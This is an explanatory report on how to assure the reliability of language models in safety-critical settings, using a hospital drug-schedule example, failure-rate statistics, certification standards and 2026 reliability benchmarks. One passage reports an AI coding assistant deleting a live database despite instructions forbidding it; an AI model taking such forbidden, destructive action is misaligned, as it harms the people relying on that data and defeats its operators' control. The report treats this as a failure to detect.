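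- An argument explains why the claim follows from smaller claims or from evidence. For example, a wrong entry might reach a nurse only if the model misreads the note and a separate check misses the mistake.
- Evidence consists of facts that people can inspect, such as test results or the design of the check.

An assurance case can include a theorem, but it usually also contains measurements and expert judgement. Its main advantage is that a critic can see where to object. For instance, a critic could point out that a separate check using a similar language model may misread the same notes as the system it checks, so multiplying their error rates would give far too low a figure.

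Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives by how much credit the assurance case gives to the AI component. The "dependability" perspective gives it as little as possible and relies on guards, which are separate components that check its output. The "trustworthiness" perspective gives the component credit because its developers have trained, restricted and tested it carefully. Despite the labels, both aim for a system people can depend on. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the contrast as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI", and they clearly favour safe use.

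They also accept that real systems will need some of each. A guard that compares a schedule entry with the doctor's note has to interpret the note, which probably requires another language model. The hospital then has to trust at least one of the two models to some extent.

### The case for trusting the component

Lee and colleagues' approach allows claims about a model itself, such as that it can't carry out some harmful task, though they don't use the "trustworthiness" label. They agree that traditional safety cases don't suit current AI, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They propose to keep revising the case, and to include expert opinion, records from actual use, and comparisons with other systems alongside test results and formal methods. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

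Comparing a new system with the one it replaces is often the most practical option. If clerks now copy orders into the schedule and make a mistake in one entry in 500, a model that makes a mistake in one in 2,000 looks like an improvement, even if nobody knows how it works. Lee and colleagues concede that a claim of "no worse than before" is weaker than a traditional argument, partly because the old system may not have been certified either. An error rate also doesn't measure whether mistakes happen together. Different clerks tend to make different mistakes, but a model that misreads an abbreviation may do so on the same day in every hospital that uses the model.

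Lee and colleagues also list mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how a model works internally. Interpretability research could provide such evidence and so answer the argument from understanding, but they caution that no one can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms.

The research on negation described earlier shows both the uses and the limits of such evidence at present. Yoon and colleagues found that confident models were more likely to overlook "not", which suggests that a hospital should test "do not give" with the drugs and doses that a model most strongly expects. But the shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found shows that a model with a good mechanism won't necessarily use it. For strong assurance, researchers would have to show that no harmful shortcut exists, which neither team attempted.

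### Four premises about a language model

An assurance case that gives credit to the hospital's language model would have to support four premises.

1. **The text carries the needed meaning.** The notes and records must contain enough information to determine what the doctor wants. This fails if "until Thursday" depends on a ward convention that nobody wrote down.
2. **Training captures that meaning.** The model must have learned the relevant patterns from the text that its developers used. This may fail for a rare drug that the text mentions only once.
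3. **The model uses what it learned on this input.** This can fail when a note follows an unexpected sentence pattern, as in Shaib and colleagues' experiment.
4. **Use resembles testing.** The test notes must be like the notes that doctors will write, or the measured error rate won't apply. Lee and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may also update a model without the hospital's control, so that the hospital is no longer using the model it tested.

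The strong version of the distributional hypothesis says that the distribution of words in a large enough body of English determines their meanings. A proof of it would support the premise that text carries meaning, but only where real writers met the proof's assumptions. Because the theorem would be about text, it still couldn't supply a convention that the doctor left out of the record.

The theorem wouldn't guarantee any of the other premises, because it could be true while each of them was false. It would still be true if developers trained a model on ten pages of text, far too little to learn from. It would also be true if a model had learned the right answer but gave a wrong one, as in the cases where Orgad and colleagues recovered correct answers from a model's internal state, or if the hospital introduced new abbreviations the week after testing.

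Some invented numbers show how little the theorem might change. Suppose that of every 1,000 notes, the text lacks the needed meaning in 1, training has failed to capture it in another, and the model fails to use what it learned in 3 more. If errors have no other causes, the model misreads at most 5 notes in 1,000. A theorem that removed the first cause would lower that limit to 4. These figures would hold on the ward only if its notes resembled the test notes.

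The hospital could also skip the separate estimates and measure how often the finished system gets an order wrong, by asking the doctors what they meant. This would count errors from missing information, poor training and unused knowledge together, and it wouldn't require a theorem about language. The hospital's confidence would depend on how many test notes it had checked and how closely they matched the ward's own.

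## How much evidence does a claim of near-perfect reliability need?

No test can confirm that a system "works every time", because the next note could always be the first one it gets wrong. Engineers therefore replace the phrase with a claim that evidence can support. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For the drug schedule, the claim might be "At most one note in a million produces an entry that contradicts what the doctor meant." This defines a failure and sets a maximum rate per note.

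### Per hour or per demand

Engineers state some failure rates per hour of operation and others per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a rate over time for systems that actively control something dangerous, and a probability per demand for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

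Civil aviation measures reliability in flight hours. US regulations define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane (14 C.F.R. § 25.4). The limit for each such condition on an airliner is one occurrence in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains that regulators started from an overall target of one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. They assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally among them.

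The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The US regulator, the FAA, also treats the figures with some caution. According to its *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA introduced them in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. itemis, a German software company, lists these limits on dangerous failures:

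| Level | Rarely used functions: failures per demand | Frequently used functions: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the boundary between the two kinds of function at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100,000 fails about once in a billion hours. This conversion from years to hours roughly accounts for the factor of 10,000 between the columns.

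The hospital's software would read notes all day, so the hourly column applies. At 50 notes an hour, even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 5 million notes. Someone who used the per-demand column by mistake would think SIL 1 allowed one in every ten notes.

itemis adds that these numbers apply to random hardware failures, and that faults in software "cannot be meaningfully assessed probabilistically". Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a good reason to use probabilities anyway. A program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose errors don't come from worn-out parts either.

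### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a system would pass all of n tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when all n tests pass. For example, if 1,000 tests all pass, the upper bound is 0.3%.

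A claim of one failure in a million notes needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed when there are failures "astronomical", but that seems too strong, since 4.7 million tests with one failure support the same claim as 3 million with none. The bigger problem is repairing the fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system, so cautious testers have to start counting again after each repair.

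Butler and Finelli tried using the improvement from each repair to predict how reliable a program would become. The program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, for a system that handles ten inputs a second. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

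Butler and Finelli also identified an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They thought this exception had little relevance to aircraft controls, but it is relevant to the hospital, because notes arrive much more slowly than computers can process them. Running 3 million old notes through a language model is therefore feasible.

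The difficulty is knowing the right entry for each note. At one minute per note, a person would need about 28 years of full-time work to check 3 million notes. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes how cheaper computing has made very long tests possible for software generally, so confidence now depends more on the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is correct.

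They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 1,000 notes is quite feasible, since it takes only 3,000 tests without a failure.

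### How much can earlier evidence help?

The 3/n rule ignores anything people knew before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) include it with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

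where a and b describe the tester's earlier belief. For a tester who starts with no idea of the failure rate, this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, this tester should expect an even chance of another 1,000, and can be 95% sure of only about 53 more.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the even-odds version to estimate that a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about 115,000 years of testing. The 342,000-year figure is larger because it comes from a 95% bound.

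Strong earlier beliefs can shorten the test, but then they supply most of the evidence. Suppose someone wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. With a = 1, the formula gives b = 999,000 hours, as if the tester had already watched the system run that long without a failure. The 1,000 hours of testing are then only a thousandth of the total evidence.

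A developer's record can't easily justify a belief that strong. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

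Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about systems that engineers have examined thoroughly. If the examination leaves the engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, they can treat n hours without failure as good evidence for another 10n. The evidence can also build up in stages. An aircraft fleet might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which takes 10,000 hours of testing, and each year without failure then justifies confidence for a longer period.

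This confidence comes mostly from what engineers believe before the test. If they are 95% sure that a system is faultless, the chance that it ever fails is at most 5% before any testing. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 3.6%, assuming that a faulty system has whatever failure rate makes the result look worst. Nobody can start with such a belief about a language model, because everyone knows that these models make mistakes. The argument from understanding, which supports the belief for conventional software, isn't available either.

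Experts could instead say that they are confident of a low failure rate, but any remaining doubt can add more to the chance of failure than the rate itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider what can be concluded from an expert's claim when some uncertainty is inevitable. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one note in 1,000, but doesn't say how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next note could then be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate.

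### Many steps

A low failure rate per step can still mean that most long tasks fail. If a task has 1,000 steps, each succeeds 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that they all succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 1,000-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/1000), or about one failure in 100,000 steps. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300,000 steps without a failure.

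The 37% figure assumes that steps fail independently. Failures might instead come all at once, for example because a corrupted drug list makes every step fail in one task out of 1,000. Each step would then still succeed 99.9% of the time, and so would the whole task. But if exactly one of the 1,000 steps failed in every task, the success rate per step would be the same and no task would succeed. At the stricter rate of one failure in 100,000 steps, a task's chance of failing is at most 1% however the failures cluster, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

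An early mistake in a chain of steps can also change the input to later steps. If a system files a note under the wrong patient, the steps that follow may all work correctly and still produce a dangerous schedule. Success rates measured on correct inputs then no longer apply.

Engineers who combine several unreliable components are especially tempted to assume that the components fail independently, which can greatly overstate the system's reliability. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each program is wrong on one input in a million and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail in about one hour in 100 million, but it could fail in as many as one hour in 100 if the errors were not independent.

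Feasible tests can't show that such programs are independent enough. If two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably miss it. Where researchers have been able to test for independence, programs have fallen well short of it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The FAA's guidance sensibly counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

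### Why language models are harder to test

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are random samples of what the system will face in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system, to estimate the chance of an error on a random input. The paper studies classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A profile is much harder to write for a language model, because people can type anything into it.

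Making up test notes doesn't solve this. Suppose a hospital generates 3 million notes by putting different names and dates into 3,000 templates. If the model treats all the notes from one template alike, the hospital has in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one failure in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Even that bound applies only if doctors' notes follow the templates in the same proportions as the test notes.

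Random samples contain few of the most worrying notes. If one note in 100,000 mentions a rare drug, a sample of 3 million notes will include only about 30 that do. Even if the system makes no errors on those 30, its error rate on notes that mention the drug could still be nearly 10%.

Reliability also depends on how software is used, which can differ between sites and change over time. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 nobody could reliably convert test results from one environment to another. Doctors may write shorter notes once they see that the software copes with them, which would make the old sample out of date. This problem is bigger for companies that build general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that these companies typically don't know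 where customers will use a model, so whoever builds the application has to identify the hazards and safety requirements.

Model updates limit how much evidence a user can collect about any one version. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 notes a day, and its supplier replaces the model every 90 days. Even if staff check every entry and find no errors, each version produces only 90,000 clean results, enough to bound the error rate at one in 30,000. The hospital could never reach a bound of one in a million from its own results unless it had good reason to count evidence from earlier versions. Freezing the model would help, but the hospital would miss any improvements.

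People may not agree on what counts as an error. If two doctors disagree about one note in 200, a test of 3 million notes includes 15,000 with no agreed answer. Leaving these out makes the test easier, because notes that doctors dispute are probably also hard for the model. Settling them by majority vote could mark an entry as correct when it contradicts what the note's author meant. If the reviewers and the model all misread "until Thursday" in the same way, the test will count each misreading as a success, however many notes it includes.

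The best check is to ask the doctor who wrote each note, but this has to be done soon after the note is written, while the doctor still remembers. That rules out most of the 3 million old notes that made large-scale testing look feasible.

### What standards and regulators accept

Certification of conventional aviation software doesn't rest on a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a draft of DO-178B, the main standard at the time, which concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. The draft therefore described good development practice instead of setting a numerical requirement for such errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying systems by a method that couldn't establish it.

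The record since then supports the regulators, at least on aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This is good evidence for the aviation industry's methods, but we can infer little from it about a language model, because engineers specified the aircraft software in detail and examined it closely.

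IEC 61508 has a similar gap between what it recommends and what can be demonstrated. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were astonished that the standard's users still hadn't agreed on how dependable a system is likely to be if its developers follow the practices for a given level. Ashmore adds that standards are unlikely to require measured reliability because it isn't practical in every case, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

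Guidance on machine learning is newer and mostly concerns process. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. Its advice is not binding. In March 2024, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about how they chose the data, trained the model and tested it.

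The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some systems used in medicine and public benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. A supplier could truthfully declare 99.9% accuracy after a few thousand tests, but a hospital that needed no more than one error in a million would still have almost none of the evidence it required.

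British nuclear regulators took a different approach, which Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993. In their guidelines, the regulators told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good it seemed. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure. Designers had to use separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk any further.

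## How consistently do current language models perform?

Developers usually report how often a model succeeds when it attempts each task once. A hospital can't tell from that rate whether the model would read the same note correctly tomorrow, or if the doctor had phrased it differently. Finding out requires repeated tests, which several research groups published in 2026.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

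Researchers use two measures when a model attempts each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k.

Suppose model A has an 80% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent. With five attempts,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Model B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 80%. With one attempt per task, A and B have the same average score. Pass@k is the right measure when something, such as a proof checker, can recognise a correct answer, because one success is then enough. For drug schedules, the hospital needs to know pass^k. The hospital would also prefer B to A, since its staff could find out which kinds of note B gets wrong and handle those themselves.

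Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model completes in all five attempts, for 18 models on routine office tasks in real software. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, 52% would correspond to a success rate of about 88% per attempt. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits if people think models need more work. Outsiders can't check the test cases because Toloka has never published them, which also keeps models from learning the answers.

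### Twelve metrics

A more open set of tests comes from Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) identified four dimensions that recur in how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. They defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
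|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the attempts use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names, relative to normal |
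| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher stated confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the model breaks no rules |
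| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break rules |

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because averaging it with the other three could hide a rare catastrophe.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

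Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

The protocol called for five attempts at each task. Where they could, the researchers removed random sampling by setting the models to choose the most likely token every time, but the results still varied. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change with how busy the server is.

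### What the scores mean

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Wording | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
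| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Across all 15 models, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, so between about 30% and 45% of its tasks had mixed results. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share was between about 16% and 23%. The preprint from February 2026 reported lower scores because its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

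A model can score high on consistency even if it usually fails. The least accurate of the 15 succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it failed most tasks on every attempt. The scores also depend on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency, which includes its actions and costs, as 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA.

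After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. This measure matters most to a hospital that wants a pharmacist to check the doubtful entries. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 15 models but scored only 0.54, so its ratings were almost useless for deciding what to check. GPT-5.5's ratings, at 0.74, would be of some help.

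Calibration has improved more clearly in recent models, but it can't replace discrimination. A model that gets 80% of its tasks right and always claims 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence ratings don't help the pharmacist identify which entries are wrong.

A model can also decline to answer, and tests differ in how they count refusals. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) covers ten models and treats each refusal as the largest possible deviation, though a hospital might well prefer a refusal to a wrong entry. Only 82 of its 29,140 evaluations ended in refusal, but the two models it classes as high-fidelity, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, refused most often, so this rule penalized them most.

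### The same request in different words

If a model responds to what an instruction means, paraphrasing the instruction shouldn't change the result more than repeating it does. Paraphrase tests are therefore more direct evidence about whether a model responds to meaning than the other metrics are.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. The wording score is the accuracy with paraphrases divided by the accuracy with the original instructions, capped at 1. It ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to a completely different web search.

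Most of the models coped well with failed tools and renamed data fields, so rewording a request often reduced their performance more than a technical fault did. We would not expect this from a system that had understood the request.

The wording score can also miss changes in an agent's results when instructions are reworded, because it compares only totals. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks with the original wording. With a paraphrase, it fails 20 of those tasks but completes 20 that it had failed before. The outcome has changed on 40 tasks, but the wording score is a perfect 1. In the Princeton results, the model with the highest wording score, 0.96, also had the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55. That model often got different results from identical instructions, so its high wording score doesn't show that it treats equivalent instructions alike.

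*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three measures that avoid this weakness: the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly in at least one wording. A question answered correctly in four of its five wordings contributes 0, 0.8 and 1 to these measures, respectively. The study found that overall accuracy can hide inconsistent answers across equivalent wordings.

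Automatic paraphrases aren't always equivalent to the original prompts, which could make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts. Two judges checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning, preserved the constraints of the task, read naturally and really changed the wording. For 23 rewrites, at least one judge either rejected it or failed to return a valid judgement. If a similar share of GPT-4o's paraphrases were defective, Rabanser and colleagues' agents may have lost some accuracy because the paraphrases slightly changed the task.

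The study ran each of the remaining 262 rewrites four times and found its results robust to the rewording. However, it compared overall rates of choosing one option, so choices on individual prompts could still have changed. It also cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) similarly warns against generalising from results for one language, model or type of constraint.

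Programmers can rewrite code by rules that preserve what it does, so nobody needs to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used such rewrites on a benchmark in which models predict a program's output. Models generally did slightly worse on the rewritten programs, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse, as it also did when the researchers kept the program and changed its input.

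GPT-5.2's original score therefore seems to have depended partly on the particular text of the tests. These programs and their outputs may have been in its training data, since the benchmark was public, but the study doesn't establish the cause. That possibility is a reason for the hospital to test a model on notes that can't have been in its training data.

### Two failures that an average would hide

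In 2025 an AI assistant made by Replit, a programming-tools company, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate gives such a deletion the same weight as a misnamed file. If the assistant did this once in 1,000 tasks and completed all the others, its success rate would be 99.9%.

A journalist reported in 2024 that a New York City government chatbot had given business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. Its correct answers to other people did not help someone who asked one question and got such advice.

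Rabanser and colleagues think their metrics could have exposed both problems before release. For Replit, they point to measuring harm severity and checking whether the ban on deletion held when rephrased. For New York, they point to measuring calibration and checking whether repeating a question changed the answer.

This seems too optimistic. If the Replit assistant deleted a database once in 1,000 tasks, a test that ran 26 tasks five times each would miss it about 88% of the time (0.999¹³⁰). Asking the chatbot the same question repeatedly would show whether its answer changed, but a chatbot that always gave the same illegal advice would have perfect outcome consistency, so someone who knew the law would have to check the advice.

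### Sorting questions to the Prime Minister

Public bodies also use language models to sort and summarise information before anyone makes a decision. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how stable the resulting evidence is. GPT-4o assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that British MPs had asked the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups, for example with and without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

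Measured against human coders' labels, the set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. An official who compared only accuracy would miss how much the choice of set-up affects individual labels.

When Yorke ran one set-up five times without changes, the label varied for only 5.4% of the questions. The choice of set-up therefore probably mattered more than random variation. She can't fully separate the two, because she ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment and the model could have changed in between.

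How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. The five most common topics were the same under every set-up, so the choice of set-up would not change a broad account of what MPs asked about. But the two largest topics swapped places under three set-ups, which would matter to anyone deciding which topic should come first.

The main set-up was 69.6% accurate on all the questions and 79.0% accurate on those where all eight set-ups agreed. The set-ups agreed on about 900 questions, but on 191 of these their label differed from the human one. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but this is still a clear reason not to treat agreement as proof. Eight set-ups of one model can share its mistakes, just as separately written programs turned out to fail on the same inputs.

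Yorke also tried a rule that sends an output to a human reviewer if the model's score for it is below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up, so an office that changed its set-up but kept the rule could go from reviewing two in five outputs to almost none. The score was the probability of the most likely topic at one chosen token. In set-ups where the model reasoned first, that token could come before the final answer, so the score wasn't necessarily the model's confidence in the label it gave.

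GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might be more accurate and more stable, but the problems with averages, agreement and review rules don't depend on the model's age. Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave many of the measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. Some UK guidance covers stability explicitly, but the documents don't consistently call for reports of changing answers or shared errors.

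### Is reliability improving?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, but the results for Google's models show a larger improvement. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, overall reliability rose from 0.73 to 0.85, which removed 44% of the shortfall from a perfect score. Accuracy improved faster, from 52.8% to 80.0%, which removed 58% of its shortfall.

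Other companies' results fit the pessimistic conclusion better. On Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have released stronger models since, so the trend may already have changed.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider two objections to their own view. They don't expect the trend they measured to continue in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they became rare enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current methods will reach it. They acknowledge that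 both replies are judgements rather than results.

The research organisation METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 2026 figures are at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

METR relates success to task length with an S-shaped curve. A curve of that type through these two points has the equation

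ln[p / (1 − p)] = 0.83 × ln(16 hours / t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. On this curve, the model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than 4 minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about 14 seconds. Nobody has measured success rates that high, and 16 hours is a minimum, so these figures only illustrate how quickly task length falls as the required success rate rises.

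The same curve also supports a more hopeful view. If it keeps its shape as models improve, each doubling of the task length at 50% success also doubles the length at every other success rate. Copying a drug order into a schedule takes a person about a minute. Models would reach 99.9% success on one-minute tasks after about two more doublings, and one failure in a million after about 14.

The most accurate agents in the Princeton tests failed on about one task in five, 200 times the failure rate that 99.9% accuracy allows. That comparison is too harsh for a model that reads drug orders, because most of the test tasks are harder and most failures on them would hurt nobody. But even a perfect score on either benchmark couldn't show that a model is reliable enough for the hospital. By the 3/n rule, success on all 165 GAIA tasks would only put the failure rate below about 1.8%, and success on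 the 26 τ-bench tasks would only put it below about 11%. Repeating the same tasks adds little, since a model that can do a task once will probably do it again. British nuclear regulators let designers assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and 1.8% is about 180 times that.

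## Can a dependable system contain a component that only usually works?

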